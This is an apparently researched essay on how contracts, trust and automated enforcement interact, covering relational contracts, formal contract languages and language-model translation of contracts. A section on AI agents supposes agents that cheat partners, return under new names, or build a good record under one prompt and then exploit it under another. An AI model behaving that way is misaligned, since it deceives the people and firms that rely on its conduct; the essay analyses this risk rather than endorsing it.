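The third practice is to leave enforceable terms unenforced. Levy cites a study of divorce by Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser, in which couples commonly worked out custody and child support themselves, knowing roughly what a court might decide. The possibility of a lawsuit affected the bargain even if neither spouse filed one.

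Automatic enforcement can leave people no time to reach such bargains. Levy describes car lenders who remotely disable a vehicle as soon as the borrower misses a payment. When a lender has to send someone to collect the car, the borrower may have a few days to find the money. Levy acknowledges that cheap enforcement can help poor people who have valid claims but cannot afford a lawsuit. Whether it helps them overall depends on how often they are owed money rather than owing it.

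In the 1990s, Lisa Bernstein found a related pattern among American grain and feed merchants, who take disputes to their trade association's arbitrators. While merchants want to keep trading, they make allowances for each other, such as accepting a late shipment or informally adjusting a price. Once the relationship has broken down, they expect the arbitrators to apply the written terms strictly. A merchant can therefore safely accept one late shipment without losing the right to insist on punctuality later. A program that enforces the written terms from the start applies them strictly even while the merchants still want to keep trading.

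A program can allow forbearance by giving the customer an option to waive a claim. For example, it could charge a late supplier 10 unless the customer presses a button to cancel the fee. But if the customer is busy and does nothing, this program collects the fee, whereas under a paper contract the delay would pass without a charge. An easy fix is to make the program wait for him to file a claim.

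The low cost of leniency under a paper contract is harder to restore. If a buyer would have to spend 12 to pursue a paper claim for 10, he loses nothing by letting it go. If he can file the claim with one click, he gives up 10 each time he doesn't, so he will let a supplier off only if he expects something worth more than 10 in return, such as better service in future. An employee who lets a supplier off may also have to justify it to a manager. On a public ledger, other suppliers may see whom the buyer has let off and ask for the same treatment.

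The programmer must also decide when the right to claim expires. If it never does, a customer can overlook ten late deliveries and then claim for all of them at once when he wants a discount. If each claim expires after 30 days, he has to decide whether to claim before he knows whether the supplier is unreliable or has just had a bad month. A court can consider how the parties have behaved, and may treat years of accepting late deliveries as a waiver.

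The button also covers only the kinds of leniency someone thought to include. Suppose the customer accepts 90 units instead of 100 because the supplier helped him out during a shortage last spring. A program whose only button waives late fees would still record a breach.

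## Formal terms and trust between repeat partners

A customer who overlooks a late delivery usually expects to deal with the supplier again. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin, to find out how far businesses rely on such expectations.

Legally, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. Yet all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellations expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept such cancellations. One, whose firm made paper, said you can't expect a customer to take paper he has no use for.

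None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been through a trial over a contract. Many deals had no agreed terms to sue over. A packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that 59.5% to 75% of them, depending on the year, had no agreed conditions or no binding contract.

Other pressures kept these people to their word. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. Unhappy customers did not reorder, and gossip about bad suppliers spread through trade associations and country clubs.

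Contracts still mattered when a great deal could go wrong. More than 100 lawyers, for example, produced a 400-page contract for the sale of the Empire State Building. People also sued when they had no future business to protect. Macaulay thought the most common business contract case in the appeal courts was a dealer suing a manufacturer that had cancelled his franchise.

Macaulay's sample was not random, and he called his findings preliminary. Bozovic and Hadfield later did another small set of interviews and again found that companies relied on informal enforcement. But these companies wrote customised contracts, went over them with their lawyers when problems arose, and often amended them.

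The law professor Ian Macneil developed a broader theory of relational contracting, beginning with a long article in 1974. Kay explains in *Think before you tear up an unwritten contract* that the meaning of a contract often depends on the social context in which people make it and carry it out. Macneil placed exchanges on a scale. Near one end, a motorist buying gas on a highway he rarely uses needs to know only the price. Near the other end, an employer and a long-term employee work out their duties as they go and try to preserve the relationship.

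Economists use a narrower definition of relational contracts. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) describes them as informal agreements that people keep because of the value of their future relationship. With this definition, economists can calculate when a promise will hold.

### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose a customer promises a supplier a bonus of 8 at the end of each year in which she helps him through shortages. Both know whether she helped, but no court can verify it, so he could keep the 8 after she has helped. If he did, she would never trust him again, and the two would fall back on the best arrangement that needs no trust, which is either a formal contract or no dealings.

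Let *T* be the gain from cheating once, *V* the yearly value of the relationship to both sides together, and *F* the yearly value of the fallback. The discount factor *d* is what 1 received next year is worth today. Cheating destroys *V* − *F* every year from next year on, which is worth

*d*(*V* − *F*) + *d*²(*V* − *F*) + *d*³(*V* − *F*) + … = *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*V* − *F*).

The promise holds if

*T* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × (*V* − *F*).

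*From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* (Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, 2022) derives this condition with 1/*r* in place of *d*/(1 − *d*), where *r* is the yearly interest rate. The two expressions are equal because *d* = 1/(1 + *r*). Jonathan Levin called the condition the dynamic enforcement constraint in 2003.

If *d* is 0.8, then *d*/(1 − *d*) is 4. If the relationship is worth 5 a year and the fallback is worth 2, cheating costs the customer 4 × (5 − 2) = 12. That is more than the 8 the customer would keep by cheating, so the customer pays.

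The condition combines both sides' losses because the two sides can adjust the price. If necessary, the supplier can accept terms that leave her no better off than the fallback, so that the customer receives the whole 3 a year and has the most to lose. If both sides are tempted, the condition combines their temptations too. The promise would survive if the supplier could also gain 3 by cheating, since 8 + 3 is less than 12, but not if she could gain 5.

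Formal enforcement can change any of the numbers:

| Effect of formal enforcement | Temptation | Relationship, per year | Fallback, per year | Cost of cheating | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| Improves the fallback | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 | No |
| Improves the fallback and reduces the temptation | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Improves only the relationship | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 | Yes |

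In the second row, better courts have improved the parties' fallback, which is to do business without trust. The customer now has less to lose by cheating, so the supplier no longer believes his promise, and the two earn 3.5 a year instead of 5. The promise holds only while the fallback is worth 3 or less. If better enforcement raises it to between 3 and 5, the parties are worse off than with bad courts.

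They might promise a smaller bonus. A bonus of 6 would be small enough if nothing else changed, but it might buy less help and reduce the relationship's value to 4.5. Cheating would then cost only 4, so the bonus would have to shrink again.

In the third row, a court can verify part of what the supplier does, such as how quickly she answers emergency orders. The contract pays her 3 for that part, so only 5 depends on the customer's honesty. Gibbons and colleagues cite a similar combination at Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that paid workers a fixed rate for each piece they made, plus a discretionary bonus for dependability, quality, ideas and cooperation.

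The fourth row covers formal terms that are too crude to work alone. If a contract based on a poor measure of performance would be worse than no dealings at all, improving the measure makes the relationship more valuable without changing the fallback, so larger promises become credible. Once the measure is good enough to support a contract without trust, further improvement also raises the fallback.

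Contracts can also move the temptation to break a promise from one party to the other. In an example from Gibbons and colleagues, a company owns a laboratory and promises to market its inventions, even some that would hurt the company's existing products. Suppose keeping this promise could cost the company 8, while breaking it would cost 6, so the promise fails. If the laboratory instead becomes a separate firm with the right to market its own inventions, the company can no longer refuse to market them. The laboratory must now promise to hold back the most harmful ones. If it would gain only 5 by marketing one of those, this promise holds.

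The calculation assumes that each side knows how much the other values the relationship. The economist Marina Halac points out that most models assume this, although companies sometimes break promises unexpectedly. First Boston and Goldman Sachs cut discretionary bonuses without warning, and IBM abandoned an unwritten understanding that it would not lay people off. In the example, a fall in the relationship's value from 5 to 3.9 would be enough to make cheating worthwhile, since it would then cost only 7.6. The supplier might not notice the change until the bonus failed to arrive.

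### Fines and controls that displace goodwill

The condition assumes that people care only about money. Experiments suggest that formal enforcement can also weaken other reasons for keeping a promise.

In a 2000 article, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a study of ten day-care centres in Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled over the next few weeks and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine.

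Parents may have felt that the fine gave them permission to be late. They may also have concluded that nothing worse would happen if they were. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels, so the study does not show how parents would respond to a fine of 500 shekels.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of control in a laboratory in 2006. One player had 120 points and could pass some to a partner, who received double the amount. Before he chose, the partner could either leave him free or require a minimum. The average amounts he passed on were:

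| Minimum the partner could require | Partner left him free | Partner required the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Weak control backfired because many people who would have given much more than the minimum took it as a sign of distrust and gave less. A minimum of 20 forced selfish players to give enough to outweigh this loss. When Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two lower minimums, control again reduced goodwill, but usually not by enough to make control unprofitable.

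In a 2002 working paper on incentive contracts, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported experiments in which employers offered a wage and asked for a certain effort. Some employers could also fine a worker caught doing less. The fines reduced voluntary effort so much that the two sides together gained less than they did without fines. Employers still earned more with fines, because they paid lower wages and kept a larger share of the smaller total. A company's profits are therefore a poor guide to whether its contracts destroy cooperation.

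Later gift-exchange experiments, in which employers offer generous wages in the hope of extra effort, help explain why incentives can reduce voluntary cooperation. According to *Incentives Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2025), the loss can persist after the incentives end and also occurs between repeat partners. It comes mostly from employers offering lower wages, and to a lesser extent from workers becoming less willing to repay a good wage with extra effort. A company that adds penalties to a contract might therefore keep more goodwill if it does not also cut the price it pays.

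### Contracts that support trust

Studies of real companies mostly find that formal contracts and trust go together. In 2002, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger published a survey of managers who bought information services from other firms. Managers with more customised contracts also described more open and cooperative relationships, and having both was associated with better performance.

For a 2009 study, Michael Ryall and Rachelle Sampson read 52 contracts for joint technology projects. Firms that frequently made such deals wrote more detailed contracts, and were more likely to include penalties, than firms that rarely made them. This is the opposite of what one would expect if trust simply replaced formal terms.

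The largest review, by Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau in 2015, combined 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. Contracts, trust and shared norms tended to occur together and were jointly associated with greater satisfaction, better performance and less opportunism.

Such studies cannot easily show that contracts create trust. Two companies that already trust each other may take on larger projects, which need longer contracts. Companies that fall out early may never appear in a survey. Combining 149 studies gives a more precise estimate of the correlation but does not remove a bias that most of them share.

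The laboratory results show cause and effect, but only for a narrow kind of enforcement, in which a fine or a minimum applied to exactly the behaviour that people had been regulating through goodwill. Business contracts often cover other matters, such as who owns an invention or who pays if the project ends early, so they can reduce the gain from cheating without replacing the promises that matter most. Judy Lewent, then chief financial officer of the drug company Merck, told Gibbons and colleagues that in its best deals "we put the contract in a drawer and build a relationship on top".

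Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, varied trust and enforcement separately. Groups of seven employers and ten workers traded for 15 rounds. Workers could always choose any level of effort after accepting an offer. To create high or low trust, the researchers showed employers real choices from earlier sessions in which workers had behaved either well or badly. There were three main levels of enforcement:

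- **Weak.** Employers could break their wage promises, and everyone received a new identification number each round.
- **Medium.** Employers had to pay the promised wage, but the numbers still changed.
- **Strong.** Employers had to pay the promised wage, and the numbers stayed the same, so they could recognise workers who had treated them well.

With weak enforcement, trust made no difference, because employers broke their promises and workers soon stopped believing them. With medium enforcement, employers who trusted their workers offered higher wages and got more effort in return. But too many workers accepted the higher wages and put in little effort, so employers gradually cut their offers.

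Trust led to large and lasting gains when enforcement was strong. Trusting employers paid well at first, learned which workers responded to good pay, and kept making them good offers. Distrustful employers paid little from the start, so they never found out who would have responded. When trust was low, better enforcement achieved little or nothing.

Enforcement supported goodwill here because it applied to the employer's obligations and left the worker free to show good faith, whereas the fines in the earlier experiments restricted the worker. Bartling and colleagues also tested an even stronger form of enforcement and found that it could replace trust, as one would expect when a contract specifies everything.

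### Code between strangers and between partners

*Smart contracts and transaction costs* points out that in a relational contract, people can break their word, and others punish them afterwards. Code that prevents the breach removes a risk, but also a way of learning about a partner.

Suppose half of all suppliers always deliver on time, while the other half do so only 40% of the time unless something forces them. A customer who buys without protection and receives one delivery on time can raise his estimate that the supplier is reliable from 50% to

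0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 71%.

After three such deliveries, the buyer's estimate that the supplier is reliable is 94%. If a program holds so much of her money that even an unreliable supplier would deliver on time, his estimate stays at 50% however often she delivers. He then has no better idea whether she will help when he needs something the program does not cover, such as extra units in a shortage. She learns equally little about him from payments he could not have stopped.

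But without protection, the two might never start. Suppose the customer has to pay 10 in advance for something worth 13 to him, and loses the money if it does not arrive on time. Since 70% of deliveries are on time, he can expect

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9,

so he does not buy from a stranger. If a program holds the 10 until delivery, he can buy safely, and an honest supplier without a reputation gets her first customer.

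The two can combine these advantages by writing the price into code and leaving a bonus to the customer's discretion. The customer then risks little in the first deal but can still show that he pays when he doesn't have to. As the two learn about each other, they can reduce the deposit and rely more on trust. They would need to agree on this early, because a later request for a larger deposit could look like an accusation.

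Code can harm partners who already trust each other, even if they never use it. A program that makes it safe to trade standard goods with strangers raises the value of the fallback, as in the second row of the table on enforcement. It reduces the temptation to cheat only for promises it can check. Help during a shortage is hard to define in advance, so the customer would still be tempted to keep the whole 8 and would have less to lose by doing so. Gibbons and colleagues found the same danger when formal agreements become cheaper to make after circumstances change.

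### Contracts chosen by AI principals

An AI agent that hires others for its owner also has to decide how much to leave to trust. In 2007, Ernst Fehr, Alexander Klein and Klaus Schmidt published an experiment in which people made this choice. A principal could offer an agent three kinds of contract:

- **An incentive contract** paid a wage and imposed an enforceable fine if a check found too little effort.
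- **A trust contract** paid a generous wage in advance and relied on the agent to repay it with effort.
- **A bonus contract** added an unenforceable promise of extra pay for good work.

Most people came to prefer an incentive contract to a trust contract, but most chose a bonus contract over an incentive contract. Agents worked harder under the bonus contract, and many principals paid what they had promised. If everyone were selfish, no principal would have paid a bonus once the work was done, and only the incentive contract would have produced more than minimal effort.

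In *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025), Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Wu gave language models the same three types of contract. According to the summary in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), models acting as principals tended to choose enforceable incentives over contracts that relied on trust. When the models deliberated more, their behaviour moved closer to what theory predicts for selfish players.

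This fits the behaviour of the AI sellers who never adapted a unit under a renegotiable option. That behaviour may be right when the other side is an equally selfish agent. With people, an AI principal that always chooses the fine could lose the extra effort that a promised bonus would have brought. It would also never see evidence of its mistake, just as the distrustful employers never learned which workers would have repaid a good wage.

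AI agents differ, however, in how readily they help a partner. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* includes a game in which an agent can give up some of its own reward to look up a warning that mainly helps a teammate. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up every time, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 90% of the time, and Fable 5 only 27%. A partner would therefore need to know which model it was dealing with before relying on its help.

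### What an AI agent stands to lose

A promise between AI agents is credible only if whoever controls the agent's behaviour would later lose something by cheating. An owner usually loses little by shutting down an agent, so the loss from cheating has to fall on the owner. Three features of AI agents make this hard to arrange.

**An owner can shut them down.** The discount factor has to include the chance that the relationship continues. In the original example, it was 0.8 and the cost of cheating was 12. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the owner will shut down the agent and abandon its relationships, the factor falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Cheating then costs

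0.72 / 0.28 × 3 ≈ 7.7,

which no longer covers a temptation of 8.

A known end date makes promises harder to rely on, because a partner who breaks one on the last day has no future dealings to lose. In an experiment by Bartling and colleagues, effort dropped sharply near the end, even in groups with high trust and strong enforcement. If a company replaces its agent every December but each new agent honours the old promises, the relationship can continue.

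*Smart contracts and transaction costs* notes that reputation works poorly when people trade under pseudonyms that others cannot link to past conduct. The same problem can arise with agents, because their owners can rename them. If an agent that cheats can return under a new name and find an equally trusting partner, it loses nothing by cheating.

New names therefore have to be expensive or start with little trust. In the example, a fee of 10 for a new name would deter an agent from cheating. The agent would pay it a year after cheating, so it is worth 8 today. Without a fee, partners could limit every new agent to the fallback of 2 a year until it had proved itself. This trial would have to last five years, because a cheater would lose only 7.1 in four. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when pseudonyms are cheap, honest newcomers bear this kind of loss too, because they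 have to go through the same trial.

**An owner can copy an agent.** Suppose ten copies of an agent serve ten customers who share information. With a fallback of 3.5, each customer's lost business costs the owner 6. If one copy cheats, the owner gains 8 but loses all ten customers, which costs 60. A promise that would fail between two partners alone is therefore credible when the copies share a reputation. But if all the copies cheat on the same day, the owner gains 80 and still loses only 60. Customers could prevent this by setting different due dates for their bonuses, as long as the others heard of the first breach in time.

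A partner also learns little from an agent's name if the owner can change the agent's instructions. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell in which prompts for cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish roles changed how GPT models treated their partners. An agent could build a good record under one prompt and then exploit that record under another.

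Even when an agent's instructions are fixed, its partners may not know what it values. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the reward designers specify for an AI system to an incomplete contract, and concludes that nobody can be sure what the system is optimising. A supplier who does not know whether an agent cares about next year's profit cannot work out what the agent has to lose.

It may therefore be safer to attach the reputation to the company that runs the agent. The businessmen Macaulay studied could consult Dun and Bradstreet credit ratings, which stayed with a firm even when its salesmen changed. A similar register for AI agents would have to record who controls each agent and link every copy and new name to that owner. Owners could still close a company and start another, so partners would have to be as cautious with a new company as with a new agent.

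## Formal languages for obligations

Anyone who puts a contract into code has to write its duties in a language that a computer can process. Szabo's vending machine needs only one kind of instruction, which is to release the product if a customer inserts the price. Eliza Mik (2017) points out in *Smart Contracts* that this instruction covers little of a sale. For instance, the seller can print a warranty on the machine, but the machine cannot carry it out.

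*Contract as Automaton* (Flood and Goodenough, 2015) uses a very simple loan agreement as a test case. A bank will lend a company $1,000 if the company asks for it on June 1, 2014. The company must repay $550 on June 1, 2015, and $525 a year later. It also promises to stay solvent and pay its taxes on time. If it breaks a promise and does not fix the problem within two days of a notice from the bank, everything it still owes becomes due immediately.

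| What the language must express | Example from the loan | Is "if X, then transfer Y" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The bank and the company | Only as accounts that send and receive money |
| Events | The company misses a tax payment | Yes, if someone reports the event as data |
| Time | Two days after the notice | Only if the program also stores the date of the notice |
| Duties | The company must pay $550 | Only if the program already holds the money |
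| Permissions | The company may ask for the loan | Partly, since the program can wait for a request |
| Powers | The bank's notice starts the two-day period | No, because a notice moves no money |
| Consequences of breach | Both payments fall due at once | No, because this creates a new duty |

A power is the ability to change somebody's duties. The company's request is another example, because it creates the bank's duty to hand over $1,000 by the next day.

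The duty itself is the hardest part of a contract to express. Unlike a program step, which either runs or does not run, a duty can also be violated, and the violation gives the other party a claim.

### The loan as a set of payments

Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000), in *Composing contracts*, built financial contracts from ten basic operations, which they called combinators. The operation `and` joins two contracts, `or` lets the holder choose between them, and `give` swaps the two sides. From these basic operations they built others, such as `zcb`, which pays the holder a given sum on a given date. In slightly simplified notation, the company's side of the loan is:

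```
loan = zcb "2 Jun 2014" 1000 USD
       and give (zcb "1 Jun 2015" 550 USD)
       and give (zcb "1 Jun 2016" 525 USD)
```

The bank's side is `give loan`. The company does not have to borrow, so the full contract is `european "1 Jun 2014" loan`, which lets it choose on that date whether to take the loan.

A program can work out the value of such a contract from the values of its parts. At an interest rate of 5%, the repayments are worth

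550/1.05 + 525/1.05² = 1,000,

which is exactly what the company receives. At 4% they are worth about $1,014, so the company should not take the loan. At 8% they are worth about $959, and the right to borrow is worth about $41. The same method works for any contract built from the ten operations, including one that nobody has traded before, as long as the program has a model of future interest rates and prices.

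Payments can also depend on what Peyton Jones and colleagues call an observable, meaning a quantity whose value both parties will agree on. Their example is the noon temperature in Los Angeles.

None of the ten operations describes a missed payment. The expression `give (zcb "1 Jun 2015" 550 USD)` treats the company's payment as certain, so the values above assume that the company pays. The parties could add an observable for whether the company has defaulted, but they may not agree on its value.

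A program that runs a financial contract has to allow for money that never arrives. Lamela Seijas and Thompson's *Marlowe* presents a language for running such contracts on blockchains. If a deposit does not arrive by its deadline, a Marlowe contract continues with a fallback that the parties wrote in advance.

### The loan as an automaton

Flood and Goodenough wrote their loan as a finite automaton, a simple model of a machine that is always in exactly one of a limited number of states. Formally, it consists of a set of states *Q*, a set of events Σ, a starting state, a set of end states and a transition function

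δ: *Q* × Σ → *Q*,

which gives the next state for every combination of state and event. The loan has 27 states and 20 events, so the full table has 540 entries. Most of them leave the state unchanged.

If all goes well, seven events take the loan from start to finish: the signing, the request, the bank's payment, the first due date, the $550 payment, the second due date and the $525 payment. If the company misses the first payment, the loan moves to "payment missed", and a notice from the bank moves it to "borrower notified". If the company pays $550 within two days, the loan returns to its normal course. Otherwise, the company owes $1,075.

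An automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the next event, so the current state must include anything from the past that still matters. This restriction makes automata easy to analyse. A program can check whether every state has a response to every event, whether the loan can reach a given state, and whether two drafts always lead to the same result.

Flood and Goodenough wrote a loan contract as a regular expression, a one-line pattern meant to match every sequence of events that completes the contract and no others. They found that 82 of its 109 symbols (75.2%) deal with defaults, and concluded that most of a contract's complexity lies there.

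But the pattern and the table are inconsistent. Suppose the company misses a tax payment in the first year, corrects this in time, and then makes both loan payments on schedule. According to the table, the loan ends normally, but the pattern does not match this sequence. A corrected pattern would be longer and would probably devote an even larger share to defaults, so the exact figure is wrong but the conclusion still holds.

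Others have written the same loan agreement as a list of logical rules. In a version for SWI-Prolog, a logic programming system, each rule defines the new fact that an event creates when certain conditions hold.

### "Do not deliver late; if late, pay 50"

The automaton has a state called "payment missed", but only the name marks it as a breach. Paying on time and paying after a notice are two routes through the table. The blogger gauntlet173, in *Who's to Blame?*, compares this way of modelling duties to the attitude of a driver who can afford speeding tickets and regards them as the price of driving fast.

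Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, has trouble with clauses such as "do not deliver late; if late, pay 50". Philosophers call the duty to pay a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has broken another duty.

Standard deontic logic writes O(*A*) for "it ought to be that *A*", and treats this as true if *A* holds in every ideal world. Let *t* mean that the supplier delivers on time and *p* that she pays the 50. Suppose the contract also forbids her to pay the fee if she is on time, perhaps because stray payments would confuse the customer's accounts. She then delivers late:

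1. O(*t*): she ought to deliver on time.
2. O(*t* → not *p*): it ought to be that if she delivers on time, she does not pay.
3. not *t* → O(*p*): if she does not deliver on time, she ought to pay.
4. not *t*: she does not deliver on time.

Lines 1 and 2 imply O(not *p*), meaning she ought not to pay, while lines 3 and 4 imply O(*p*), meaning she ought to pay. An axiom of standard deontic logic rules out such conflicts, so the four lines are contradictory, even though the contract is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same contradiction from a broken promise and the duty to apologise for it.

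Most contracts would omit line 2, since under them a punctual supplier simply owes no fee. Omitting it removes the contradiction, but the other lines still imply O(*t* and *p*), a duty both to deliver on time and to pay the late fee.

Dropping the axiom against conflicting duties makes things worse, because in the usual systems a duty to pay and a duty not to pay would together imply a duty to do anything at all.

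Rewriting line 3 as O(not *t* → *p*) does not help either. This formula follows from line 1 alone, but so does O(not *t* → she pays 5 million). The supplier is never late in an ideal world, so ideal worlds contain no information about what a late supplier should pay.

Later systems repair the logic in several ways, each with its own difficulties:

- **Two kinds of duty.** José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguished ideal duties from actual ones. Ideally, the supplier delivers on time and pays nothing, but once it is settled that she will be late, her actual duty is to pay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that in this system her own decision can settle the matter. A supplier who decides on Friday to miss Monday's deadline would already have an actual duty to pay, although she could still change her mind and deliver.
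- **Rules with exceptions.** Daniel Bonevac used conditionals that hold unless other information overrides them. The conclusion that she ought to pay then takes precedence over the conclusion that she ought not to. But this makes it hard to tell a duty that someone has violated from one that no longer applies. In a contract, that is the difference between a supplier who forgot to deliver and one excused by a flood.
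- **Conditional duties.** Other systems add a basic expression for "given that she is late, she ought to pay". It refers to the best of the situations that are still possible, so it does not depend on ideal worlds in which she is never late.
- **Time.** Until midnight on Monday she has a duty to deliver, and after that she has a duty to pay 50. The two duties apply at different times, so they don't conflict.

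The last repair suits most commercial deadlines and is easy to program, but it doesn't help when both duties apply at the same moment. For example, a lease might forbid dogs but require any dog in the building to be on a lead. A tenant who walks a dog through the lobby on a lead breaks the first duty and obeys the second.

### Languages with duties built in

Programming languages for contracts borrow from these logics but usually concentrate on what happens next. The computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed treating a duty as a commitment with four parts: a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. For example:

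C(company, bank, bank lends $1,000, company pays $550 by June 1, 2015).

Once the bank lends the money, the commitment becomes unconditional. The company can then fulfil or violate it, and the bank can release the company from it or assign it to another bank. Commitments therefore cover some powers as well as duties. A program can search a record of events to find which commitments are still open and which parties have violated theirs.

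Watt, Goodenough and Wong, in *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, rewrote the loan in L4, a language designed for legal rules. Its main words are MUST, MAY and SHANT. HENCE introduces what follows if a party complies, and LEST what follows if it does not. The first payment would look roughly like this:

```
PARTY Company
MUST  pay 550
ON    June 1, 2015
HENCE Second payment
LEST  Notice of default
```

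The system keeps a list of the rules in force and the time left on each. An action or the passing of a day can remove rules from the list and add others.

Watt and colleagues follow Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo in distinguishing the violation of one duty from the breach of the whole contract. If the company misses the first payment, the LEST line applies and the contract continues. The bank's duty to lend the money has no LEST line, so if the bank does not lend it, the contract ends in breach and the system records the bank as the party at fault. Legalese's *regulative rules* explains that a larger contract can use "fulfilled" or "breach" in one part as the trigger for another.

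The 2023 version still had gaps. It could not handle fixed dates, so Watt and colleagues replaced the year before the first payment with five days. It also could not cancel the remaining rules when the whole debt fell due, so a company could owe the full balance and still have a separate duty to pay the instalments included in it. If one rule required an action and another prohibited it, the system left both in force and kept running. The team planned to look for such conflicts with Maude, a programming language whose tools can explore the different ways a contract could unfold.

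The language Symboleo treats obligations and powers as equally basic, so it can state directly that the bank's notice may lead to a new duty. Catala was designed for tax and benefit laws, and its programs consist of general rules with exceptions. A Catala program could state that the company owes $550 on the first date, except that the company owes $1,075 if the debt has fallen due early. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports an error. In Stipula, the contract's state determines what each party may do, and a party can transfer an asset but not duplicate it. Its designers have also studied how to check whether money could get stuck in a contract.

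### What nobody can check, or not in time

The more a language can express, the harder it is to check contracts written in it. Flood and Goodenough note that standard contracts for financial derivatives let a party change its address for notices. A simple automaton has no place to store a new address, so it needs extra memory. But a machine with unrestricted memory can probably carry out any computation, in which case it loses the guarantees of a simple automaton.

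If contracts are written in a language that can express any calculation, no algorithm can determine for every contract whether it will ever release a deposit. Suppose a contract runs a calculation and releases the deposit when the calculation ends. An algorithm that worked for every such contract could be used to determine whether any given calculation will end, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. This limit would apply even if the parties could describe every event that might matter to them.

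Limiting the program's memory restores the guarantee in principle, but the number of states can become too large to check. Many loans have a cross-default clause, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on another, so checking linked loans means considering combinations of their states. Three loans like the one above have 27³ = 19,683 combinations, and ten have about 206 trillion. Software can often, but not always, group similar combinations or skip irrelevant ones.

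Flood and Goodenough saw this as a reason to begin with the simplest model. They worried that more powerful tools would encourage inexperienced drafters to write contracts too complicated for anyone to manage.

### Terms that code can name but not define

A program can leave a standard such as "good faith" to an arbitrator and wait for a yes or no. Mik argues that nobody could instead write a complete list of the actions that good faith or reasonable effort requires.

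The loan's promise of solvency works the same way. Deciding whether a company's assets exceed its liabilities under American accounting rules can take a good deal of judgment, but the automaton receives only the letter H. Flood and Goodenough acknowledge that their method moves much of the contract's ambiguity from the transitions to the definitions of events.

The definition of H shows the danger. It describes a company whose assets exceed its liabilities, yet the table uses H to put the company in default. A human reader will realise that the definition should say the opposite. A programmer who connected H to the company's accounts exactly as defined would put every solvent borrower in default. Testing the automaton alone could not reveal the error, because the table contains only the letter H.

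The code also does little more than name court proceedings. If either side files a lawsuit, the loan moves to a state called "litigation" and the automaton stops, leaving the rest to a court in New York. Six of the loan's 11 sections (on lending, repayment, solvency, taxes, default and early repayment of the whole debt) describe steps that the automaton can follow.

### Whether the code matches the agreement

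A program may define every event well and be easy to check, yet still differ from what the parties agreed. Mik argues that nobody can translate a contract into code without interpreting it first. A court normally interprets only the disputed words, after a dispute has arisen. A programmer has to settle the meaning of every coded term in advance, choosing between the literal wording and the apparent purpose, and filling any gaps. Mik adds that neither the parties nor their lawyers can then tell whether the code matches the document, even if lawyers helped to write it.

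The loan again shows how mistakes can survive. Its table has an entry for all 540 combinations, so it passes the test for completeness, but at least two sequences of events go wrong:

- The company misses the first payment but pays the $550 on June 3, before the bank has sent a notice. In the state "payment missed", the table has no response to a payment. If the bank's software then sends a notice and two days pass, the table requires $1,075, as if the company had paid nothing.
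- The company misses a tax payment on May 31, 2015, and receives a notice the same day. It pays the tax on June 2. The loan returns to the state in which it waits for June 1, 2015, to pass, but that date is already over. The first payment therefore never falls due. To get its money, the bank has to sue, negotiate or wait for the company to break another promise.

A program could find the second mistake, but only if someone thought to ask whether the loan can still be waiting for the first due date after that date has passed.

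Clack and Bakshi suggest a more ambitious check, a mathematical proof that the code means the same as the parts of the contract it automates. They present this as a goal and leave open whether it is possible. Such a proof would compare the code with a formal version of the legal text, which a person would have to write by interpreting that text. If the person misreads a clause and the code contains the same misreading, the proof will succeed despite the error.

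The legal text may also be hard to assemble. Clack and Bakshi note that one document may name a quantity, another give its value and a third use it. Even a simple duty to pay depends on the governing law, because government sanctions can make the payment illegal.

Mik's claim that lawyers cannot check the code seems too strong for short contracts. Before seeing the code, a lawyer could write down what should happen in 50 cases, including a late payment before any notice, and then compare those answers with what the code does. This would catch mistakes in the cases the lawyer had thought of, though it would not prove that the code is right. These tests are most useful for standard code, where one mistake could affect thousands of contracts.

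### Translating contracts with language models

Mik wrote in 2017 that software could not convert contracts into code without a significant loss of quality. Language models can now draft such code from ordinary text, so the question is how often they get a whole contract right.

Small error rates add up quickly. If a model translates each clause correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get every clause right in a 50-clause contract only

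0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. To get the whole contract right 95% of the time, it would need to be right on about 99.9% of clauses. Even that could be too optimistic, because some mistakes arise only when clauses interact. In the loan, the tax clause and the repayment clause each work when the events of one do not overlap with those of the other.

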